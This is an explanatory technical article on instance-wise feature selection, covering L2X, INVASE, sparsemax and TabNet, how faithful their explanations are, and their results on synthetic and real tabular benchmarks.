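# Models that select features separately for each input: TabNet, Sum-of-Parts and the faithfulness of their explanations

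## Selecting features for each input: the basic ideas

Instance-wise feature selection is a family of methods in interpretable machine learning. These models select a subset of features separately for each input and compute the prediction from that subset, which also serves as the explanation. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a column in a table, a word in a review or a patch of an image. TabNet uses a sequence of feature masks to make predictions from tables, and Sum-of-Parts uses a weighted sum over groups of features to make predictions from images and text.

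*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which different patients need different features. A hospital wants to predict from health records which patients with chest pain will die. The prediction uses troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, and the troponin level helps determine which other features to use. If troponin is abnormal, the next features to use are images of the heart, which show how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray could be more useful.

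Global feature selection, the older technique, chooses one subset of features and uses it for every input. In the hospital example, that subset would have to contain troponin, the heart images and the X-ray. Those features matter for the patients as a group, but a doctor would learn little from the subset about which ones matter for a particular patient. Instance-wise selection can choose a different subset for each patient.

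Most of these methods have two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the input and computes a mask, which is a vector with one number per feature. A one keeps the feature and a zero withholds its value. The predictor then computes the output from the masked input. The selector usually has to read the whole input to choose features, so the choice itself can carry information about the answer. Researchers call this failure leakage.

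A withheld feature still needs a value, because an ordinary neural network takes the same number of inputs every time. Developers fill the gap with an ablation value, which is zero in many methods, the feature's average in others, and sometimes a random draw from the feature's values in the data. If the hospital has rescaled its blood tests so that the average patient scores zero, a zero can mean either "average" or "withheld", and the predictor cannot distinguish the two from that value alone.

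### The formal aim

Write x for the full input, S for a subset of its features, x_S for the values of the features in S, and y for the label. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, state the aim of instance-wise selection as finding, for each x, the smallest S for which

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

The equation requires that someone who knows only the selected values assign the same probabilities to the labels as someone who knows all the feature values. The left-hand side averages over the values that the withheld features might have had, given the selected ones. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, the problem would be trivial, since the full set of features always satisfies the equation.

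The letter p can stand for the process that generated the data, in which case S shows which measurements matter for the disease, or for a trained model, in which case S shows which measurements matter for that model's output. Jethani and colleagues allow both readings. The two differ whenever the model has learned something false or has failed to learn something true.

The smallest subset may not be unique either. If a table records body weight in both kilograms and pounds, the two columns are equally good under the equation. A selector that picks kilograms for one patient and pounds for the next meets the aim both times, even if the switch looks odd to someone reading the explanations.

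In practice nobody solves the equation exactly. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets to check for each input, and choosing 4 patches out of 49 in a small image already allows 211,876 combinations. On real data, exact equality might also demand nearly every feature. Developers therefore minimise a sum of two terms over the training data:

−log p(y | x_S) + λ|S|

The first term is the prediction loss, and |S| is the number of selected features. The constant λ sets the penalty for each selected feature, so a higher λ gives shorter explanations and worse predictions. There is no correct value, so choosing λ means deciding how much error to tolerate. On their image datasets, Jethani and colleagues made the reasonable choice of the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model with access to all the features.

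### Six synthetic datasets with known answers

For real patients nobody knows the right S, so researchers test selectors on artificial data. The usual benchmark has six datasets, Syn1 to Syn6. Each input has 11 independent features, X1 to X11, all following the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The label Y is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^U), where U has a different formula in each dataset.

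| Dataset | U | Features that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | X1·X2 | X1, X2 |
| Syn2 | X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4 | X3 to X6 |
| Syn3 | −10 sin(0.2·X7) + \|X8\| + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4 | X7 to X10 |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn2 | X11 with X1, X2 or with X3 to X6 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | X11 with X1, X2 or with X7 to X10 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | X11 with X3 to X6 or with X7 to X10 |

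In Syn1 to Syn3 the same features matter for every input, so a global method can succeed. Syn4 to Syn6 need instance-wise selection because the sign of X11 decides which formula applies, and hence which other features matter. The exact size of X11 makes no difference. X11 plays the same role as troponin in the hospital example. Ellinson and colleagues call this a switch feature, and Jethani and colleagues call it a control-flow feature. In Syn4 to Syn6, the correct selection includes X11 for every input.

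An example from Syn4 shows what happens if a selector leaves out X11. Take an input with X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X11 = −0.5. Because X11 is negative, U is 1 × 2 = 2, and the probability that Y = 1 is 1 / (1 + e²), about 0.12. If only X1 and X2 are known, X11 is as likely to be positive as negative. When it is positive, the label depends on X3 to X6, which are also unknown. Averaging over the unknown features gives a probability of about 0.34. Since this differs from 0.12, the subset {X1, X2} fails the formal aim, and {X1, X2, X11} meets it.

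The same input shows the effect of λ. For a predictor that computes these probabilities correctly, leaving out X11 raises the expected loss on this input by about 0.13 (in natural logarithms). Including X11 is therefore worthwhile at λ = 0.05 but not at λ = 0.2, even though X11 matters. Both values are within the range that Jethani and colleagues tried, 0.05 to 0.25.

Two numbers summarise how well a selector does on such data. The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that the selector finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its selected features that are irrelevant. Comparing scores across papers takes some care because the dataset names vary. Jethani and colleagues call the switching datasets S1 to S3, and *ProtoGate* (2023), which describes a selection method for biomedical tables, uses "Syn1" for a switching dataset with an extra X3 in the formula.

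### L2X and INVASE

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "instancewise feature selection" and a method called L2X. For text, a jointly trained selector and predictor had existed since 2016. L2X starts from a finished model and looks for the k features that are most informative about that model's output, where the user fixes k in advance. It measures informativeness by mutual information, which is how much knowing the selected features reduces uncertainty about the output.

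The difficulty is that picking a subset is an all-or-nothing act. Neural networks learn by gradients, that is, by computing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and a tiny change in a score usually leaves the selected subset exactly as it was. Chen and colleagues get round this with relaxed sampling:

1. The selector network computes a score for each feature.
2. The procedure adds random noise to the scores and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one. A low "temperature" setting sharpens the result, so that one feature gets nearly all the weight.
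3. The procedure repeats this draw k times and keeps, for each feature, the largest weight it received. At most about k features end up near one, and fewer if two draws hit the same feature.
4. It multiplies the input by these weights and feeds the product to a second network, the predictor, which has to reproduce the finished model's output.

Every step has a gradient, so the selector and predictor can be trained together. After training, the model no longer uses randomness, and the explanation is the k features with the highest scores.

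Chen and colleagues tested this on film reviews cut or padded to 400 words, with k = 10. When they blanked out everything except the ten selected words, the original model made the same prediction as on the full review in over 90% of cases. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, keeping four of the 49 patches gave 95.8% agreement.

The obvious weakness is that k is the same for every input. In Syn4, three features matter when X11 is negative and five when it is not, so no single k is right for both. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removes this limit. Its selector outputs a separate probability for each feature, then includes the feature at random with that probability (a Bernoulli draw), so the number of selected features can differ between inputs. These draws have no gradient, and INVASE does not relax them into a continuous approximation. It trains the selector with an actor-critic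 method from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for the actions it tried.

A selector network draws a subset of features to keep, a predictor network guesses the label from the masked input, and a baseline network guesses it from the full input. The selector's reward for each draw depends on how the predictor's loss compares with the baseline's, with a penalty for each feature kept. Training makes draws with a high reward more probable, so the selector should eventually settle on small subsets from which the predictor does about as well as the baseline does with all the features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that the baseline is there mainly to make this reward less noisy. The selector's goal would be the same without it.

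Learning from coin tosses is slow. On one of these synthetic problems, with 10,000 training samples, Ellinson and colleagues timed INVASE at an hour and 19 minutes and L2X at three seconds.

### Sparsemax: weights that can be exactly zero

*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced a replacement for softmax that can output exact zeros without sampling. It was originally designed for attention mechanisms in language models and for problems in which an input can have several labels. Softmax never outputs a zero, however low a score is, which is a problem for a mask. A feature with weight 0.16 is only scaled down, and the next layer of a network can recover it by multiplying it by six.

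Sparsemax takes a list of scores z and returns the closest list of valid weights:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises ‖p − z‖², among all p with p_i ≥ 0 and p_1 + … + p_K = 1

The set of valid weight lists is called the simplex. For three features, it is a triangle in space, and each corner puts all the weight on one feature. Sparsemax finds the point on the triangle nearest to z, called the Euclidean projection of z. If z lies off to one side of the triangle, the nearest point is on an edge or a corner, where at least one weight is exactly zero.

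The computation subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, where τ is set so that the resulting weights sum to one. For the scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1), if only the two highest stay above zero, then (1.2 − τ) + (0.9 − τ) = 1, so τ = 0.55. The third score is below 0.55, which confirms the assumption, and the weights are (0.65, 0.35, 0).

Halving the scores gives (0.6, 0.45, 0.05). If only the top two had nonzero outputs, τ would be (1.05 − 1) / 2 = 0.025. But the third score is above 0.025, so its output would be nonzero too, a contradiction. The result therefore no longer contains a zero, and τ is (1.1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.033.

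| Scores | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.41, 0.35, 0.24) | (0.57, 0.42, 0.02) |
| (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.48, 0.36, 0.16) | (0.65, 0.35, 0) |
| (4.8, 3.6, 0.4) | (0.76, 0.23, 0.01) | (1, 0, 0) |

The features have the same order and the same score ratios in every row. Only the scale of the scores differs, but the number of zero weights goes from none to one to two. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. If the top score is at least 1 higher than the next, its feature gets all the weight.

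A zero in a mask means that the feature's score fell below a threshold that depends partly on the other features' scores. A network learns the scale of its scores during training, so two networks could rank the features identically and still produce different numbers of zeros.

Zero weights also affect learning. In the middle row, the third feature's weight stays at zero for any score up to 0.55. The gradient with respect to that score is zero over this range, so training on this input does not raise or lower the score through the mask. The feature can regain weight only through training on other inputs. The first two features still have nonzero weights, and raising the first score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to its weight and takes 0.05 from the second.

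### Selections inside the model and scores computed afterwards

The best-known explanation methods score the features of an existing model that reads all of them, rather than selecting some. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and colleagues, 2016) presents LIME, which generates random variations of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory. SHAP adds the features to the input one at a time and records how much each changes the output. A feature's score is the average change it causes over all the orders in which the features could be added.

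A LIME score near zero is an estimate of how a separate model uses a feature, and it can be wrong if the linear fit is poor or the random variations are unlike any inputs the model saw in training. A hard mask has an advantage because it is part of the model's computation, so a zero means, without any estimation, that the feature's value did not reach the predictor. But this applies only to the predictor, since the selector has still read the feature.

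L2X falls between the two. Its selection feeds a predictor, but this is a surrogate that Chen and colleagues train to imitate the original model, which still uses all its features. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) distinguish "in-situ" use, where the selector and predictor learn together as the model, from "post-hoc" use, where the selector explains an existing trained model. They class both L2X and INVASE as post-hoc, with a surrogate predictor. Covert and colleagues instead treat INVASE's predictor as the model that the selections explain, because it learns from the true labels rather than from another model's outputs. Their reading seems better if INVASE's predictor is the model being deployed, but wrong if INVASE is used to explain a different model.

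Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) note in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* that TabNet uses a single architecture for selection and prediction. It therefore has no separate model to explain.

Ellinson and colleagues ran several of these methods on the synthetic data. Each cell below gives the median true positive rate and then the median false discovery rate over 20 runs, in percent. The random forest is a global method and serves as a comparison.

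| | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 91 / 0 | 43 / 57 | 92 / 8 | 96 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn4 | 90 / 4 | 44 / 65 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 67 / 40 |
| Syn5 | 83 / 1 | 53 / 57 | 74 / 38 | 50 / 54 | 67 / 40 |
| Syn6 | 90 / 9 | 53 / 47 | 72 / 28 | 51 / 49 | 60 / 40 |

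The random forest results are the clearest argument for instance-wise selection. They are perfect when the same features matter for every input, but drop to between 60% and 67% when X11 determines which features matter. LIME's 19% on Syn1 is about the same as the 18% expected from picking two of the 11 features at random. This is probably because X1·X2 has no overall slope. Raising X1 increases U when X2 is positive and decreases it when X2 is negative, so the effects cancel out in a linear fit over a wide enough neighbourhood.

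Some of the other gaps deserve less weight. Every method in the table except INVASE needs k in advance, and Ellinson and colleagues set it to 5 for Syn4 and Syn5. In these datasets, only three features matter when X11 is negative, so at least two of the five selected features must be false. The average false discovery rate for methods with this fixed k is therefore at least about 20%.

The L2X figures are also much worse than those of Jethani and colleagues, who report true positive rates of 79% to 81% on the three switching datasets, against 44% to 53% here. They trained L2X for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and tuned k, while the L2X runs in the table took three seconds each, so the difference may be due more to training than to the method.

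### What "faithful" can mean

Such scores measure whether a method finds the features that generated the data, not whether it correctly describes the model. If a network trained on Syn4 never learned to use X6, an accurate explanation of that network leaves out X6 and scores lower as a result.

An explanation that correctly describes how a model reached its output is called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no consistent formal definition of the word in the literature. For models that select features, it can mean at least three things:

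- Sufficiency: the selected features are enough to give the output.
- No influence: the unselected features have no effect on the output.
- Additivity: the stated contributions add up to the output.

Sufficiency is the formal aim from earlier, with the model in the role of p. It is a weaker condition than requiring that the unselected features have no influence on the output. If changing the unselected features can never change the output, the selected features must be enough to determine it, but selected features can be sufficient even when the others have influence. For example, suppose a model takes the earlier table with body weight in kilograms and in pounds, converts the two columns to the same unit and averages them. The kilogram column is sufficient because the pounds column can be calculated from it. The pounds column still has influence, because a typing error there changes the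 prediction.

The example also shows how much a test of sufficiency depends on the ablation value. Replacing the pounds with zero halves the model's estimate of the weight, so the selection fails the test, but it passes if the pounds are replaced with the number that the kilograms imply.

In a model with a selector, a feature can influence the output through the predictor or through the selector. A hard mask keeps unselected features from reaching the predictor, but they can still affect which features are selected. For example, a model for Syn4 could select X1 and X2 whenever X11 is negative and X3 to X6 otherwise. X11 would then determine which features the predictor receives, even though it is never selected itself.

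Additivity alone is easy to satisfy, because many different sets of contributions can add up to the same output. If a model outputs 0.7, the contributions of two features could be 0.5 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.7 and 0. Lundberg and Lee call this requirement local accuracy and add two more. An absent feature must get a contribution of zero, and if a model changes so that a feature's effect on the output grows or stays the same, the feature's contribution must not fall. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three requirements.

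*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, explains that the contributions are unique only once one has fixed what the model's output "would be" with some features absent. Take a model that multiplies two numbers, with the input (1, 2) and the output 2. If an absent feature counts as 0, the starting value is 0 and the Shapley contributions are 1 and 1. If an absent feature counts as 1, the starting value is 1 and the contributions are 0 and 1. In both cases the starting value and the contributions add up to 2, and the contributions are the only correct ones for that choice of absent value, but the first feature accounts for half the output in the first case and none of it in the second.

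None of these three properties depends on how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg call that plausibility, and they want researchers to keep it strictly apart from faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will wrongly believe they know the model's reasons, which may be worse than having no explanation.

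They draw the practical rule that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. In the film-review experiment, running the original model on the ten selected words follows this rule and tests sufficiency. Chen and colleagues also ran a test that relies on human judgement. They showed the ten words to human readers, whose guesses about the review matched the model's verdict 84.4% of the time. This shows that the words are informative to people, but the figure could be just as high if the model had relied on something else.

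Most of the tests that do bear on faithfulness use erasure. They delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, or keep only those features and check whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Syn1 violates this assumption. When X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, the true probability is 0.12. Setting X1, X2 or both to zero moves it to 0.5, so by this test each feature alone is as important as the pair.

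So every test can measure faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), a thesis on explaining language models, still called faithfulness an open validation problem because different tests can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because any explanation is a simplification and will be wrong somewhere.

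Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and argue that a model with built-in explanations should face the same tests as an explanation computed afterwards. For example, researchers had assumed that attention weights, which a language model uses to combine the words it reads, were an explanation by design, until later experiments cast doubt on this.

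## TabNet: a sequence of feature masks

L2X and INVASE choose features once for each input. *TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021) introduced a neural network for tables that chooses them in several steps, usually three to ten. Each step computes a new mask, processes the features the mask keeps and adds its result to a running total. A final layer turns the total into the prediction.

The design borrows from decision trees. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so it uses only a few features for each input. Ensembles of trees dominated most applications with tabular data at the time. Arık and Pfister at Google wanted a neural network that was just as selective but learned by gradient descent. They illustrate this with a model that predicts income from census data, where one step uses features about a person's occupation and another uses features about investments.

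### One forward pass

TabNet replaces each category in a column such as "occupation" with a single learned number, so every column has one entry in the mask. It then computes a prediction as follows:

1. Batch normalisation rescales each feature by its mean and spread in the data. Apart from a learned scale and shift, an average value becomes zero.
2. A feature transformer, which is a block of four layers, processes all the rescaled features. Part of its output, called a[0], goes on to the first step. The model discards the rest.
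3. An attentive transformer, which is a single layer, turns a[0] into one score per feature. The model multiplies the scores by a "prior scale", P[0], and applies sparsemax. The result is the first mask, M[1].
4. The model multiplies each rescaled feature by its mask entry and passes the products to another feature transformer.
5. It splits the output into two parts. One part, d[1], counts towards the prediction, and the other, a[1], helps to compute the next mask.
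6. The model repeats stages 3 to 5 for each remaining step.
7. A function called ReLU replaces the negative numbers in every d[i] with zero. The model adds up the results and applies a final linear layer.

Write x for the rescaled features, h_i for the attentive transformer's layer at step i, F_i for the feature transformer and W for the final layer's weights. Then, with N steps:

M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h_i(a[i−1]))

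(d[i], a[i]) = F_i(M[i] · x)

output = W · (ReLU(d[1]) + … + ReLU(d[N]))

The feature transformer has four layers at each step. All the steps share two of these layers, and each step has two of its own. Sharing saves parameters, and it makes sense because every step works on the same columns.

Arık and Pfister's text gives no formula for a[0], although the first mask depends on it entirely. Three open-source versions of TabNet compute a[0] from the complete row, after batch normalisation and before any mask: a PyTorch version, whose code sciengineer (2023) quotes on GitHub in *The mask tensor M in script needs to be transformed*; an R version, in the source file *tab network*; and PyTorch Frame's version, in *Source code for torch_frame.nn.models.tabnet*. The first mask can therefore depend on the value of every feature, including those it sets to zero.

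Later masks are computed from less information than the first. The vector a[1] comes from the masked features, so M[2] depends directly only on the features that M[1] kept, and on M[1] itself through the prior scale. If a TabNet model trained on Syn4 gives X11 a zero in M[1], the second step can get the sign of X11 only from which other features the first mask selected or how it weighted them.

How to interpret the masks depends on which implementation of TabNet produced them. PyTorch Frame replaces sparsemax with softmax, "since softmax performs better" according to a comment in the code, so its masks scale features down but never remove them entirely. If a table has categorical columns, PyTorch Frame also represents every column with two numbers by default, and each number has its own mask entry. Arık and Pfister had noted that representing each category with more numbers might improve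 accuracy slightly but would be harder to interpret.

Even with sparsemax, a mask entry between zero and one changes the value that the next layer receives. The developers of the PyTorch version raised this problem in a 2020 discussion, *Research: Binary Mask vs Sparse Mask?* The mask multiplies the rescaled value of a feature, so different inputs can produce the same result. If the average age is 40 and the standard deviation is 10, a 50-year-old has a rescaled age of 1, which a mask entry of 0.5 reduces to 0.5. The next layer receives the same value for a 60-year-old with an entry of 0.25, or a 45-year-old with an entry of 1. One developer had tried nearly binary masks and recalled that they "did not change much", while the gradients exploded.

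### The prior scale and the entropy penalty

The prior scale discourages the model from choosing the same features at every step. It starts at one for every feature, and after step i it is

P[i] = (γ − M[1]) · (γ − M[2]) · … · (γ − M[i])

where the multiplication is separate for each feature. Arık and Pfister call γ (gamma) the relaxation parameter and tried values from 1 to 2 when tuning their models. At γ = 1.5, a mask entry of 0.5 leaves a feature's prior scale unchanged. A larger entry lowers it and a smaller one raises it.

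P[0] can also mark unavailable features. In an optional pre-training stage, Arık and Pfister randomly hide entries of the table, set their initial prior scale to zero, and train the model to reconstruct them from the visible entries. The R version also sets the initial prior scale to zero for missing values.

For example, suppose there are three features, the first mask is (0.65, 0.35, 0), γ is 1.5, and the attentive transformer's scores at the second step are (1, 1, 0.6).

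| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M[1] | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| P[1] = 1.5 − M[1] | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Scores at step 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Scores × P[1] | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| M[2] | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The sparsemax threshold in the last row is about 0.63. Without the prior scale, the same scores would give a second mask of about (0.47, 0.47, 0.07). The prior scale cuts the weight of feature 1 by more than half and quadruples the weight of feature 3.

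Arık and Pfister write that at γ = 1 the model can use a feature at only one step. The formula does not guarantee this, because the prior scale falls to zero only for a feature whose mask entry was exactly 1. In the example, γ = 1 gives P[1] = (0.35, 0.65, 1), and the second mask becomes (0.15, 0.45, 0.4), so features 1 and 2 appear in both masks.

sciengineer noticed this while running the PyTorch version and reported it as a bug. The report argues that an entry of 1 is highly unlikely in a table with many features, because the weights must sum to one. That seems too strong, since sparsemax puts all the weight on one feature whenever its score leads by at least 1. But nothing in the design makes this happen, and the report is right that γ = 1 does not enforce single use. A maintainer later changed the label on the report from a bug to a research idea.

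Even a prior scale of zero does not always exclude a feature. It sets the feature's score to zero, which can still be the highest score if the others are negative. If the scaled scores are (0, −0.5, −0.8), sparsemax returns (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the feature with a prior scale of zero gets three quarters of the weight. Negative scores also reverse the effect of the prior scale on features that earlier steps did not use. For example, a prior scale of 1.5 lowers a score of −0.4 to −0.6 instead of raising it. Negative scores should be common, because the attentive transformer applies batch normalisation to the scores before it multiplies them by the prior scale.

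A separate term in the training loss encourages sparse masks. For each mask, the model computes the entropy

−Σ_j M_j · log(M_j + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It averages this over all steps and inputs and adds the average to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ_sparse. The entropy is zero when one feature has all the weight and largest when all the features have equal weight. In the example it is 0.65 for M[1] and 1.03 for M[2], and the maximum for three features is 1.10.

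Arık and Pfister varied both settings on a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. Their main model, with γ = 1.5 and λ_sparse = 0.0001, classified 96.99% of test cases correctly.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 96.99 |
| γ = 1.0 | 96.67 |
| γ = 3.0 | 96.49 |
| λ_sparse = 0 | 96.50 |
| λ_sparse = 0.01 | 93.87 |

A strong penalty clearly lowers accuracy. The other differences are half a point or less, and some could be noise, since Arık and Pfister don't report how much these results vary across repeated runs. It seems TabNet could drop the entropy penalty on this dataset and lose very little accuracy.

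### Combining the masks into one explanation

A model with five steps produces five masks for each input. To get a single list of importances, Arık and Pfister weight each mask by the size of that step's contribution to the running total:

η[i] = the sum of the entries of ReLU(d[i])

The aggregate importance of feature j is then

M_agg,j = Σ_i η[i] · M_j[i] / Σ_j Σ_i η[i] · M_j[i]

Every mask sums to one, so the denominator is the sum of the step weights, and the aggregate is a weighted average of the masks. If the step weights in the example are 2 and 1, feature 1 gets (2 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.22) / 3, or about 0.51. The full aggregate is about (0.51, 0.41, 0.09). Feature 3 has a small share because only the second step used it, and that step has half the weight of the first.

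The reasoning behind the formula is informal. Arık and Pfister observe that if F_i were linear, a mask entry would act as its feature's coefficient, and that the model combines the steps linearly even though each step is nonlinear. They also reason that a step with only negative entries in d[i] contributes nothing, so its mask should not count. This is sensible, but the step weights leave out the final layer W, so a step can have a large η and barely change the prediction if W multiplies its output by small numbers. The aggregate also does not show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, because its entries are never negative.

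### Results on the synthetic datasets

Arık and Pfister tested TabNet on Syn1 to Syn6 with 10,000 training samples. They evaluated its predictions, not its choice of features, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
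| No selection | 0.578 | 0.789 | 0.854 | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| L2X | 0.498 | 0.823 | 0.862 | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| INVASE | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| Global | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| TabNet | 0.682 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

TabNet and INVASE perform about equally well, with each ahead on three datasets and a margin of 0.001 on Syn6. TabNet is smaller, with at most 31,000 parameters here compared with 101,000 across INVASE's three networks. Both perform much better than a network that uses all 11 features, which suggests that the irrelevant features hurt performance substantially with this amount of data.

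The comparison with "Global" is harder to interpret. Global is a network that is given only the features that matter somewhere in the dataset, so it doesn't have to find them. On Syn2, those are the right features for every input, so no selector can improve on them, yet TabNet beats Global by 0.019. The gain must come from something other than selection, perhaps from a network that is better at fitting squared terms.

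For the switching datasets, Arık and Pfister conclude that TabNet improves on global selection by removing features that are redundant for a given input. TabNet's lead in AUC is 0.002 on Syn4 and 0.005 on Syn5, smaller than the standard deviations of its scores (0.017 and 0.009). Its lead is clear only on Syn6, at 0.020, and that is about as large as its lead on Syn2, which selection cannot explain. The AUC figures show that TabNet predicts well on these datasets, but they are weak evidence that its masks follow the switch.

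Arık and Pfister show the masks as pictures and don't report true positive or false discovery rates for them. On Syn2, the aggregate masks are almost entirely zero outside X3 to X6. On Syn4, one step concentrates on the switch feature, X11, and the irrelevant features (X7 to X10, which are in neither group) get almost no weight. A global method could also drop those four. The harder test is whether X3 to X6 lose their weight when X11 is negative. Arık and Pfister describe the selection as accurate but give no numbers for this.

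The pictures and the AUC table also come from different models. For the pictures, Arık and Pfister trained on 10 million samples instead of 10,000 because this gave "sharper selection masks". They also used wider networks and trained them for longer. Few real tables have 10 million rows. The masks of the models in the AUC table were presumably blurrier, but it is unclear by how much.

TabNet needs less data when the problem is easier. mlverse's *Interpretation tools*, a guide to the R version, fits TabNet to 5,000 rows of a simplified Syn2 in which the label depends on the sum of X3 to X6 rather than on their squares. The fitted model gives those four features by far the highest importance. This suggests that the basic mechanism works, but a linear model could also find a plain sum.

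### Mushrooms and incomes

Arık and Pfister also looked at two real datasets. In one, the task is to predict whether a mushroom is edible. Odour is the most useful feature, and a model that uses only odour is right more than 98.5% of the time. TabNet reached 100% test accuracy and gave odour 43% of the total importance. In earlier work by other researchers, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which all score features after training, had given odour less than 30%.

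Arık and Pfister count the higher share in TabNet's favour, since one would expect odour to matter a lot. But no correct percentage is known, and the other scores did not describe this TabNet model.

On the Adult Census Income dataset, where the task is to predict a person's income, TabNet reached 85.7% accuracy. Arık and Pfister compared its ranking of 12 features with published rankings, including one from SHAP and one from XGBoost, a popular ensemble of decision trees. A selection of the ranks shows how far they agree:

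| | SHAP | XGBoost | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Occupation | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Relationship | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Capital gain | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Hours per week | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Marital status | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Race | 12 | 11 | 11 |

Arık and Pfister call TabNet's ranking consistent with the others. Over all 12 features, its rank correlation is 0.64 with SHAP and 0.71 with XGBoost, where 1 is perfect agreement. SHAP and XGBoost agree less with each other, at 0.48. TabNet's ranking is therefore not unusual, but the methods disagree enough that this is a weak test. Marital status is second in one list and ninth or tenth in the others, probably in part because the relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model can use either column. A ranking over a whole dataset is also little evidence of whether the mask for a particular person is right.

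### InterpreTabNet: pushing the masks apart

*InterpreTabNet* (Si, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that TabNet's masks are harder to read than the word "sparse" suggests. In its tests on the Adult data, each mask highlighted several features for the same person, and the masks overlapped. Even with only two steps, TabNet's masks together covered every feature.

They partly blame the entropy penalty, which is computed separately for each mask. In a two-step model of a table with four features, the average entropy is 0.69 if both masks are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and it is still 0.69 if the second mask is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) instead. The penalty is therefore the same whether the steps use the same features or different ones.

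InterpreTabNet changes two parts of the model. It treats each mask as a random draw from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which is the relaxed form of sampling that L2X also uses. It then adds a reward to the training objective for masks that differ:

r_M · Σ_{i≠j} KL(Q_i ‖ Q_j)

Here Q_i is the distribution from which the model draws the mask at step i. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The constant r_M sets how strong the reward is. Masks that each concentrate on a few features can differ more easily than masks that cover everything, so the reward also tends to make them sparse.

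As r_M rises, the masks become sparser and accuracy falls. Si and colleagues chose r_M by training the model with a range of values and checking whether the masks met readability criteria, such as having at least two or three important features, while accuracy stayed competitive. On the Adult data they settled on r_M = 9, and the strongly weighted features no longer overlapped between steps. This lack of overlap is partly built in, because the training objective rewards it and r_M was tuned to produce readable masks.

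They measured test accuracy on seven datasets, averaged over 20 runs:

| Accuracy (%) | InterpreTabNet | TabNet | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 87.42 | 85.55 | 86.60 | 86.20 |
| Forest cover | 94.75 | 94.18 | 92.30 | 86.38 |
| Poker hands | 99.50 | 99.00 | 75.57 | 78.47 |
| Mushrooms | 96.62 | 99.94 | 99.69 | 100.00 |
| Customer churn | 72.96 | 76.22 | 77.29 | 77.86 |
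| Diabetes | 55.37 | 56.91 | 61.44 | 60.87 |
| Higgs boson | 53.08 | 52.94 | 72.70 | 72.62 |

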